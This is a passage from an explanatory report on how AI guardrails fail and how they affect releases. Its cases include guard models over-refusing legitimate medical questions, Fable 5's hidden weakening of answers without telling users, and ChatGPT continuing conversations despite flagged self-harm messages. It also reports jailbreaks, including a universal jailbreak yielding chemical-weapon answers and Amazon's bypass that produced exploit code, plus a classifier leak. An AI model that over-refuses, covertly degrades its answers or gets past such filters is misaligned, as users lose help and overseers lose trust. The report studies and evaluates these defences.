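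A scale is also of little use if nobody receives the reports. Anthropic's program for Fable 5 lets anyone report a cyber jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, but doesn't pay for reports. Its program for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks remained restricted and strictly limited what participants could disclose. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, excluded jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent Grok's maker evidence of a universal jailbreak, including answers about a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

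By November, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had taken up the idea. It proposed grading jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, as Ferreira reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026). Ferreira compares the system to CVSS, the standard scale for rating flaws in ordinary software. A shared system should make ratings easier to compare between companies, but the Forum represents the developers whose models are at issue, so independent grading would still have to come from someone else.

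## Failures that need no attacker

Guardrails also fail when nobody is trying to get past them. A guardrail stops a harmful request only if the request reaches it, the classifier flags the request, and the system responds in a way that helps.

share of harmful requests handled well = c × d × r

Suppose a guardrail checks 80% of harmful requests, its classifier flags 95% of those, and 50% of the flags lead to a useful response. The system then handles 38% of harmful requests well. A perfect classifier would raise that only to 40%, while getting a useful response to 90% of flags would raise it to 68%. Benchmarks of guard models measure only the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags.

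### A stop signal that took effect late

In the bug bounty for Anthropic's prototype classifiers, the system sent up to 128 extra tokens of text after flagging an answer, and one participant's apparent universal jailbreak depended on that text. The classifier had flagged the answers correctly, and the fault was in the surrounding software. Sharma and colleagues concluded that red-teamers should test the infrastructure as well as the classifiers.

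In English, 128 tokens is roughly 95 words, about a fifth of an average Claude.ai answer. Even a leak this short was serious because the output classifier usually stops an answer before the harmful part appears, so the next 128 tokens are the most important ones to withhold.

This participant was looking for weaknesses, but if the fault had reached a public product, anyone whose answer the classifier flagged could have received the extra text.

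A more accurate classifier would not have fixed this, because the software would still have ignored its flags. Developers can catch such faults by testing the finished system with text they know the classifier will flag, then checking how much of it reaches the user's screen. They can repeat this test whenever the software changes.

Teams that deploy guardrails also need to test what happens when the classifier gives no verdict, as happened with some of the guard models in Young's study. If a check times out on 0.5% of requests and the software lets those through, a classifier that misses 0.5% of harmful requests in testing will miss about 1% in use.

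### Election answers inside and outside the app

A guardrail can also work in one product and be missing from another. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a dispute about chatbots' answers to voters was partly about whether this had happened.

The consultancy Dewey Digital tested seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, using questions copied from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of the October answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

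The broadcaster NPR asked the companies about these results. Anthropic's spokesperson Michael Aciman replied that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's report. The researchers had done part of the work through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses to reach the model. The nonprofit said it had checked Claude's API answers against its web answers internally and found them comparable.

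If the nonprofit is right, missing safeguards can't explain Claude's error rate. But "comparable" means little without knowing how many questions were tested. Researchers would need about 180 questions per route to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 33% and 20% wrong answers. With 40 per route, they would probably miss it.

Anthropic had run its own tests with more than 600 election prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of them and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. These figures don't measure how often the models answered correctly. If the nonprofit's API requests ran without web search, Claude would have had to rely on its training data, which may have predated this year's deadlines.

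Web search is not a guardrail in the narrow sense. A safety classifier would probably miss a wrong election deadline because the sentence looks harmless. A grounding check that compares the answer with the election office's page could catch the error if the page is current.

NPR also tested five chatbots by posing as three invented New York voters. All five at first declined to recommend candidates. After two or three messages, all but Gemini gave lists to the liberal and the conservative voter, but none gave one to the independent. OpenAI objected that the test deliberately sought a particular response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Aciman said that Claude's lists answered the criteria in the prompts, and that requests for voting advice appeared in about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in one September week. Both replies are relevant to how many voters receive such lists,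 but neither explains why the other four chatbots gave lists to the liberal and the conservative but not to the independent.

Anthropic had also recently updated Claude's default instructions on Claude.ai to improve its answers to such requests. That change doesn't affect other companies' apps that use Claude with their own instructions. By contrast, the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 also check requests that arrive through the API. A safeguard attached to the model rather than to a single app can protect every product built on that model.

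In February 2024, Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts called the findings of an earlier election test "meaningless" because they didn't mirror what a person would typically experience with a chatbot (Fortune, 2024). Roberts said developers who use the API should read Meta's guide to responsible use, but he wasn't sure whether the guide specifically covered elections.

An API test is weak evidence about a company's own chatbot, but better evidence about other products built on the same model if their developers add no safeguards. Improving the classifier in the company's own app would not protect people who use those products. To protect them, the company has to move the check to the model itself or tell the developers which safeguards to add.

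### One threshold for several languages

From September, the nonprofit's researchers also put four of the questions to the chatbots in Spanish, for races in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. Gardner reports that 32% of the Spanish voting responses were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. When the Spanish responses cited official sources, only 15% of the links led to a page in Spanish.

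Guardrails may explain only part of this gap, because the 32% combines refusals with technical errors. Spanish is one of the world's most widely used languages, and the gap could be larger in languages with much less text for training and testing.

A guardrail can become less accurate in another language even if its developer applies the same threshold to everyone. Suppose a classifier flags any text with a logit above 0. In each language, the scores for harmless and harmful text follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.5. The averages below are invented:

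| Language | Average score, harmless text | Average score, harmful text | Harmless text flagged | Harmful text missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English | −4 | 3 | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Language A | −3 | 4 | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| Language B | −3 | 2 | 2.3% | 9.1% |

Speakers of languages A and B get about six times as many false alarms as English speakers, but the remedies differ. In language A, all scores are one point higher, so the developer can restore the English error rates by raising the threshold to 1 for that language. In language B, the scores for harmless and harmful text are closer together, so no threshold can restore both error rates. The developer needs a better classifier, probably trained on more examples in that language. Because the false alarm rate is the same in both languages, a developer can distinguish these cases only by testing both harmful and harmless text in each.

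### Long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". It gave the example of a chatbot that correctly suggests a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later gives an answer that breaks its rules. Matthew and Maria Raine, who are suing OpenAI over the death of their son, quote this statement in their *First Amended Complaint* (2025).

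The complaint also cites two results from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5. On requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o, the model their son used, scored 100% in single-prompt tests and 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The second test may have been harder in other ways, so length may not explain the whole drop. Both scores measure the main model's training, which a separate guardrail is supposed to back up.

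Long conversations would be riskier even if safeguards never got worse. If a system handles each risky message correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that it mishandles at least one of 100 is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A separate classifier that reads one message at a time doesn't become less accurate as a conversation gets longer, but it lacks context. "I can't do this anymore" could be about algebra homework or suicide, and the earlier messages may show which.

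Giving the classifier the whole conversation at every turn takes much more computation. In a conversation with 100 turns of 200 tokens each, the classifier processes 20,000 tokens if it reads each turn once, but about a million if it rereads everything at every turn. Developers can reduce the computation by caching earlier work or keeping a running summary of warning signs, although a summary may leave out an important detail.

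A classifier trained on long conversations would therefore help, but the surrounding system must also store the relevant history and pass it to the classifier. OpenAI's "safety context", which combines warning signs from several conversations, is one such change to the system.

### 377 flagged messages

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that its moderation system analyzed every message and image he sent and flagged 377 messages for self-harm, scoring 181 of them above 50% and 23 above 90%. They also allege that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, but that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

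These are allegations, not court findings. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) reported the same counts from the original complaint on the day the parents filed it in August 2025, before OpenAI would have had to hand over internal records for the case. The lawyers may therefore have obtained the scores by running the chat log through OpenAI's public moderation tool. If so, the scores show what the tool could detect, but not that an alert existed at the time.

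OpenAI denies responsibility. In a November 2025 court filing, it called the death a tragedy but said ChatGPT hadn't caused it and had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). According to the filing, he had also told ChatGPT that he had shown significant risk factors for self-harm for several years before he began using it. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use and deliberately worked around its safety filters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The family disputes this account.

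Some of these claims are compatible. ChatGPT could have suggested sources of help 100 times without OpenAI's systems ever ending a conversation or alerting a person. The case then depends partly on whether repeating the suggestion was enough as the warning signs increased. If the teenager did disguise his intentions, that might explain some of the main model's answers, but not a failure to act on messages that the moderation system had flagged anyway.

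If the counts are right and the system produced them at the time, better text detection would have made little difference. Even a threshold of 90% would have produced 23 alerts about one user. The parents also allege that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced a rule to refuse discussions of self-harm with an instruction never to "change or quit the conversation". If so, staying in the conversation was company policy, which a more accurate classifier would not have changed.

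His parents allege, however, that OpenAI's moderation tool gave the last photograph he uploaded a 0% score for self-harm, although it showed preparations for his death. If that is correct, the classifier missed a clear warning. A better image classifier might have caught it, especially if it had also received the earlier messages.

Deciding how to respond is harder than counting flags. Showing a hotline number does little harm if the flag is wrong, so one moderately high score can justify it. Contacting a parent or the emergency services is a serious intrusion and needs stronger evidence, such as many high scores within a few days. A system can apply this kind of rule with an existing classifier if it keeps a record of flags and has trained people to review them.

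According to Hendrix, the parents are seeking age verification, parental controls and stronger safety measures generally. OpenAI has since launched parental controls (Claims Journal, 2025). These can help only if the account is linked to a parent and the system warns that parent in time.

More cases may clarify what OpenAI's systems recorded and who acted on it. OpenAI reports that a California court has combined a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued the company over various alleged violations. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that those eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they shouldn't count as eight independent accounts.

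### A stock refusal in place of medical advice

The Raines fault OpenAI for letting conversations continue, but cutting people off can harm them too. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a guardrail replaces a chatbot's answers to dangerous medical questions with a standard refusal.

The researchers wrote 1,100 harmful queries in ten categories, including poisoning, overdose and suicide. For comparison, they took 1,000 harmless questions from the US medical licensing exam. They placed each guard model in front of several chatbots. If the guard flagged a query, the user got a stock refusal and the chatbot never received the query.

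Li and colleagues report that the small versions of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma each blocked over 98% of the harmful queries. The same versions had much lower catch rates on Young's prompts, 57.6% and 44.9%. Li and colleagues' detailed evaluation gives false-positive rates on the exam questions of 6.4% for Llama Guard and 1.3% for ShieldGemma, but their main results table gives 7.4% and 5.3%. A hospital choosing between the two guardrails would need to know which pair is right, because ShieldGemma makes about a fifth as many false alarms as Llama Guard by the first pair and about 70% as many by the second.

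In one of these false alarms, Llama Guard blocked a question about how clinicians can prevent two sedatives from suppressing an intensive care patient's breathing. A better classifier could reduce such errors. The false alarm rates may not apply to the short, worried messages that patients send, because exam questions are carefully written and usually describe a case in full.

The larger loss came from the harmful queries that the guards correctly flagged. The researchers had GPT-5-mini score every response from 0 to 1 for "safe helpfulness". A response scores 1 if it leaves out usable harmful details and gives informative, clinically appropriate guidance, such as a general safety principle and advice to see a doctor. The published score is the average over all 1,100 harmful queries, as a percentage. The researchers found 91% agreement between GPT-5-mini and human annotators on unsafe content,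 but they report no such check for helpfulness.

| Chatbot | Unsafe responses, no guard | Unsafe responses, Llama Guard | Safe helpfulness, no guard | Safe helpfulness, Llama Guard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.6% | 0.1% | 96.2 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 20.7% | 0.1% | 81.3 | 1.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 38.9% | 0.1% | 65.3 | 1.3 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 61.8% | 0.1% | 37.6 | 1.3 |

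Llama 3.1 already handled most of these queries well. Putting Llama Guard in front of it prevented about 17 unsafe responses but blocked 1,085 queries. OpenBioLLM, a medical chatbot, gave unsafe responses to most of these queries. With that model, the same guard prevented about 680 unsafe responses and blocked far fewer queries that would have received good advice.

Most of the collapse follows directly from how the system works. If the guard blocks a share b of the queries, the helpfulness score is:

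H = (1 − b) × H₁ + b × H₂

H₁ is the average score for responses to queries that get through, and H₂ is the score for the stock refusal, which was 0. If b is 98.6% and H₁ is Llama 3.1's usual 96.2, H is 1.3, which matches the published score. A perfect classifier would block every harmful query and reduce H to 0.

The formula also helps with another inconsistency in the paper. One table gives ShieldGemma's detection rate as 98.5%, but the count beside it, 1,044 of 1,100, works out to 94.9%. If the count were right, Llama 3.1's helpfulness score with ShieldGemma should be about 4.9. The published score is again 1.3, which fits the 98.5% rate much better.

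OpenAI's moderation tool, which the study also tested, blocked 46% of the harmful queries. When placed in front of Llama 3.1, it halved the helpfulness score to 50.8, while the rate of unsafe responses stayed at 1.6%. The tool seems to have blocked queries that the chatbot would have handled safely and let through the ones that it got wrong. A classifier would help if it caught the queries that the chatbot gets wrong, so a developer needs to test the two together.

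The study followed no patients, so these scores don't measure injuries. But someone who asks about an overdose may be in danger, or with someone who is, and need the number for emergency services or a poison center. A bare refusal provides neither. If the refusal were rewritten to include that information and scored even 0.5 for helpfulness, the system's score with Llama 3.1 would rise from 1.3 to about 51 with no change to the classifier.

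A developer with a fairly safe chatbot could check its answer instead of blocking the question. An output check that stopped only Llama 3.1's unsafe responses would preserve nearly all of its helpful ones. With a chatbot like OpenBioLLM, which gives unsafe responses to most such queries, a well-written fixed message is safer.

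## Whether guardrails bring frontier models out sooner

Developers also claim that guardrails let them release powerful models sooner. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which the company released, withdrew and released again within 22 days in June and July 2026.

### One model in two forms

Anthropic calls its most capable tier of models Mythos-class. It announced the first, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, but the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave access through Project Glasswing instead. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the first 12 partners were all US technology or financial firms that run critical infrastructure, and that about 40 more US software companies soon joined. They were supposed to fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them.

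Anthropic said at the time that it hoped to offer the same level of capability to everyone once it had safeguards that reliably prevented misuse. On June 9 it decided it had them and released one underlying model in two forms. It gave existing Glasswing partners Mythos 5, without the cyber guardrails, and released Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model).

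Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes the testing behind this decision. A bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although AISI had made progress toward one in a short first round of testing. Anthropic released the model anyway, aiming to catch any such jailbreak before anyone used it at scale.

Guardrails let Anthropic release most of the model's abilities and hold back the rest, rather than having to release all or none. Where the classifiers didn't fire, Fable performed about as well as Mythos 5.

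### "Weeks or months"

Anthropic wrote at launch that it had tuned Fable's safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". It didn't estimate the time saved until August 7, when it narrowed the biology filter. It wrote then that holding Fable back until the safeguards were much better would have delayed general access by "weeks or months". The estimate concerns only the biology filter, and Anthropic didn't explain how it was made.

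The narrower filter came 59 days after launch. If Anthropic had held Fable back until then, and the work had taken just as long, the public would have waited about eight more weeks. The work might have gone faster without the June crisis, or more slowly without the complaints and real traffic that help a developer find false alarms. So "weeks or months" is plausible, but eight weeks is only a rough estimate because it is based on work done after the release.

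How much time the broad filter saved also depends on the user:

| Group | When Mythos-class abilities became available for their work |
|---|---|
| First Glasswing partners | April 7 |
| Most programmers, writers and office workers | June 9 |
| People with everyday questions about health or biology | August 7 |
| First researchers in the life sciences program | By September 1 |

The filter brought the second date forward. It did little for the last two groups, because Fable mostly passed questions in their fields to Opus. A developer can therefore truthfully say that guardrails sped up a release even though some customers waited almost as long as they would have without guardrails.

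### A guardrail that users couldn't see

At launch, Fable also had a guardrail aimed at people building their own advanced AI models. It covered requests on topics such as designing AI chips or the software for training very large models. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers whose models might be as dangerous as its own but less well protected.

For requests about cybersecurity and biology, users got a notice and an answer from Opus. Here Fable itself kept answering, but the system weakened its answers without telling the user. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quoted the original wording of Fable's system card, which listed changes to the prompt, adjustments to the model's activations and small amounts of extra training as ways to weaken answers. Anthropic estimated that the guardrail would affect about 0.03% of traffic, Goldman reported in *Anthropic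 walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic chose a hidden guardrail partly for speed. In a statement that Willison reproduced, the company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one could be narrower, which let Anthropic "ship quickly with very few false positives". This reasoning is sound up to a point, because attackers learn from each refusal, and even a fairly weak guardrail may work for a while if they can't tell when it has fired.

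But honest users also can't tell whether a poor answer means the model is bad at the task or the system has weakened it, so they have no reason to try another model or report a false alarm. Outsiders can't check whether there really are "very few" false positives. The open-model researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere.

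Anthropic reversed the policy within two days of launch, apologized and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It said flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, and warned that users might get more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Hiding the guardrail may have saved little time, since Anthropic could begin the switch that same week. It mostly let the company put off making a visible guardrail accurate.

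### Amazon's report and the order of June 12

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, also tested Fable in its first days. Amazon's researchers got past the guardrails and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Amazon told Anthropic about the problem. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and then discussed it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Herrera and Nolan. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials.

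The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and mentioned a "national security threat" without giving details. An official said the administration had spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. At 5:21 p.m. a letter from the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a license. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

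In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went beyond Amazon's findings and wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The letter relied on a 2018 export control law, using a power that an expert told Reuters the department had never used. Other experts doubted that the law applied, because customers use these models over the internet and don't receive a copy.

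### Two accounts of the same bypass

Administration officials thought the bypass was serious, but they objected more to Anthropic's response. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, they said that the bypass unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities and that Anthropic didn't take the request to fix it seriously enough. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

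The officials also had expectations before the launch. On June 2, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), the order created a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that Fable would be the first test of the order.

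Anthropic disputed most of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the vulnerabilities minor and already known. The company later reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find them too. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything, and another told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release.

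Some outsiders agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that Amazon's examples gave an attacker nothing new. On the severity scale that Anthropic later proposed, a jailbreak with no capability gain gets the lowest rating. But easy examples can't show the limit of what a technique could achieve. That would require testing the bypass on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. The officials cited no such test to support their claim about full cyber abilities, and Anthropic's published comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in the report.

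The government had a reasonable point about the guardrails. Anthropic had relied on its filters to release a dangerous model, and within days a tester got past one of them, though the result was harmless. Anthropic answered that it had predicted such jailbreaks, and that recalling a model over a narrow one would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the standard to everyone. This is hardly an exaggeration, since Herrera and Nolan report that many AI security experts say every current model is open to some form of jailbreak. A workable rule needs a threshold for how severe a bypass must be before a model is recalled.

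The order may also have had causes unrelated to the bypass. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that officials had approved a list of 111 organizations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when asked. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Better guardrails might not have prevented a dispute over who could use the unguarded version.

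### The classifier that brought Fable back

Senior Anthropic engineers went to Washington that weekend. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, wrote that the issue was serious but "should be easily resolved". But the talks had stalled by the following Tuesday.

As part of the solution, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that when the technique gets through, the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1.

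Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. If its researchers held that view of the old safeguards, the technical case for the ban was weak, but this is Anthropic's summary of their opinion.

The withdrawal took Fable offline for about 19 of the 59 days between its launch and the narrower biology filter, so the public gained about 40 days of access compared with a launch on August 7. This figure is a guess, because a later launch might also have been met with an order, perhaps over a different bypass.

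The agreement may affect how quickly later models come out. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. An administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. If that holds, developers will have to convince the government, as well as themselves, that the guardrails are good enough.

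### A release pause in November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that by late November Anthropic, which Amodei runs, had paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches. The company did so because it had found that its misuse classifiers weren't yet good enough for more capable models.

Some press coverage confused this pause with another delay announced in the same essay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, correctly described a delay in training. The headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, instead referred to a release. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quoted Amodei's sentence about the classifiers but also reported that the public release would be six weeks late.

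*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes in full a passage in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed "the pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks". Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. This delay, from November to January, was mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft, so it isn't evidence about guardrails. Anthropic did give its classifiers as the reason for the release pause, which makes that pause relevant evidence.

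A classifier can become inadequate without getting any worse. Suppose a developer accepts at most 5 units of expected harm from a release. If H is the harm the model would cause without a guardrail, and m is the share of that harm that gets past it, the developer needs:

m × H ≤ 5, so m ≤ 5 / H

If H is 100, a guardrail that lets through 5% of the harm is good enough. If the next model could do four times as much harm, the guardrail can let through only 1.25%. So a developer that releases increasingly dangerous models has to keep improving its guardrails to keep the risk at the same level.

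Guardrails affect the release date in a similar way. A developer that insists on them can release a model only when both the model and the guardrails are ready, plus any time for outside approval:

release date = max(model ready, guardrails ready) + approval time

Suppose a model is ready on day 0, a broad filter would be ready on day 10, and a precise one on day 60. Ignoring approval, the model comes out on day 10 with the broad filter, which is 50 days earlier than with the precise filter but 10 days later than with none. In June, Anthropic emphasized the time saved over waiting for a precise filter. In November, no filter that met its standard was ready, so the models could not be released yet.

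### OpenAI's staged release

OpenAI also staged a release that year, initially limiting access to GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to the legal publication Lawfare in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The request alone doesn't show that the guardrails were flawed. A staged release delays general access however well the guardrails work, but it also gives the developer time to fix problems before the whole public can exploit them.

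OpenAI's trusted-access schemes, such as Daybreak Blue for vetted cyber defenders, work much like the division between Fable and Mythos. If OpenAI had only one setting for everyone, it would have to refuse defenders, help attackers, or delay release until its classifiers could tell them apart. Vetting some users lets it release the model to everyone else with broad filters.

Some of the speed that developers credit to guardrails may therefore come from vetting users. The Glasswing partners got Mythos Preview nine weeks before the public got Fable because Anthropic had chosen them, not because a classifier made the model safe. Vetting can give a few thousand people early access, but it wouldn't be practical for hundreds of millions, so a developer needs automated checks for a general release.

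Delays can happen under either approach. A developer that makes good guardrails a condition of release will sometimes have to wait for them, as Anthropic did in November and OpenAI partly did with Astra.

### What Anthropic would have done otherwise

Nobody can measure how much time the guardrails saved, because Anthropic never tried to release Fable without them. The only estimate comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in presenting its broad filters as worthwhile. Shortly before the launch, it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and Herrera and Nolan put its valuation at $965 billion.

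There are still two reasons to believe that Anthropic would have held Fable back. In April, before it needed to defend Fable's false alarms, it announced its condition for a general release. And in November, when its classifiers fell short, it paused general releases. The pause is better evidence than a statement about what Anthropic would have done, because pausing costs sales. The cost to shareholders is less clear, since Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the day of the essay. The jump may have had many causes, including hopes that competitors would slow down too.

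Instead of withholding the model, however, Anthropic could have released Fable on June 9 with the narrower classifier for biological weapons that it had used on earlier models. Compared with this option, the broad biology filter saved no time. It made the release safer but caused many more false alarms. Anthropic was no longer certain that the narrow classifier was enough, but commercial pressure might have pushed it, or a less cautious company, to accept the risk.

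A developer could make its claim easier to check by recording before a launch which safeguards it would accept and when it expects each to be ready. Outsiders could then compare the plan with what happened. Johnson reports that Anthropic has begun giving evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access", so they could make this comparison.

### Safer releases, more total harm

As the example of 1,000 requests near the start showed, a guarded release causes less harm than an unguarded one but more than no release. If a model would cause 100 units of harm without guardrails and they let 5% of it through, releasing it with them causes 5 units and withholding it causes none. (Real harm may not fall in line with a classifier's miss rate, because attackers can try again.)

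Over several models, guardrails can lower the risk of each release and still raise the total. Take a developer that accepts up to 5 units of harm per release and has five models:

| Model | Harm without guardrails | Released if there are no guardrails? | Harm with guardrails |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| A | 2 | Yes | 0.1 |
| B | 4 | Yes | 0.2 |
| C | 20 | No | 1 |
| D | 60 | No | 3 |
| E | 100 | No | 5 |
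| **Total from released models** | **6** | | **9.3** |

Without guardrails, the developer releases two models, which cause an average of 3 units of harm each. With guardrails, it releases all five. The average harm per model falls to 1.9 units, but the total rises from 6 to 9.3. This resembles what economists call risk compensation, in which people who feel better protected take more chances.

Without guardrails, the five models together would cause 186 units of harm, so the total rises only if the guardrails let through more than 6/186 of that harm, or about 3.2%. A developer could also keep the total down by using better guardrails to lower its limit on harm per release rather than to release more dangerous models.

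Overestimating the guardrails is a greater danger. If the developer believes that 5% of the harm gets through but the true figure is 20%, total harm is 37.2, of which model E causes 20. Had the developer known the true figure, it would have withheld models D and E. Overrated guardrails can therefore lead to more harm than having none, because without them the developer would have withheld the most dangerous models.

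Anthropic acknowledges part of this effect. It wrote in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that the new safeguards "enable us to safely release it for general use". In the same card, it rated alignment risk (the risk that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions) as very low, but noted that general availability created new pathways to harm. Filters for questions about viruses or hacking do little to stop a model from behaving badly during an ordinary task.

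### What withholding gives up

Withholding a model deprives companies of the work it would have done better. In Fable's launch announcement, the payments company Stripe reported that the model made a change throughout a 50-million-line program in a day, a job that would have taken a team over two months by hand. Stripe was an early customer and Anthropic chose which reports to publish, so this is probably a favorable case. But a full comparison has to count such benefits as well as the harm.

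Amodei makes a broader version of this argument. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the first of the two essays, argues that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is reckless. The November essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". These arguments are about building AI and apply less directly to releasing it, since a developer can build a model and keep it from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

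Attackers can use less guarded models whether or not Anthropic releases its own, so the claim that those models will fill the gap doesn't by itself show that a release reduces harm. Suppose a competitor's poorly protected model causes 40 units of harm, and releasing Anthropic's model with guardrails would add 5. The release lowers the total only if it also prevents more than 5 units of the competitor's harm. It might do so by helping defenders fix flaws or by pressing the competitor to improve its guardrails.

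Amodei believes such pressure works. Job candidates who choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that this usually has good effects but objects that Anthropic's success also pushes competitors to race toward more powerful AI, and that its own standards are still too low. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further and calls for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. For these critics, the figure of 5 units of harm from a guarded release leaves out the largest risk, because it includes misuse of the current model but not harm from the more powerful models that a faster race would bring.

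The choice is also usually between releasing a model now and releasing it later. If a guarded model causes 5 units of harm a year, releasing it eight weeks early adds about 0.8 units, while waiting means losing eight weeks of its benefits. A short delay is worth more if the developer uses it to improve the guardrails, because the improvement keeps preventing harm after the release. Vetted users can have the model during the delay. Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview to find flaws in their software throughout the nine weeks before Fable came out.

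## Whether guardrails speed deployment inside companies

A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model rarely needs government permission to launch it, but it often needs approval from its own legal and security teams. Vendors and consultants suggest that guardrails can speed up this approval. The idea is plausible, but no published controlled study appears to have tested it. The available figures come from surveys and customer data, many of them from companies that sell guardrails or related tools.

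### How approval could get faster

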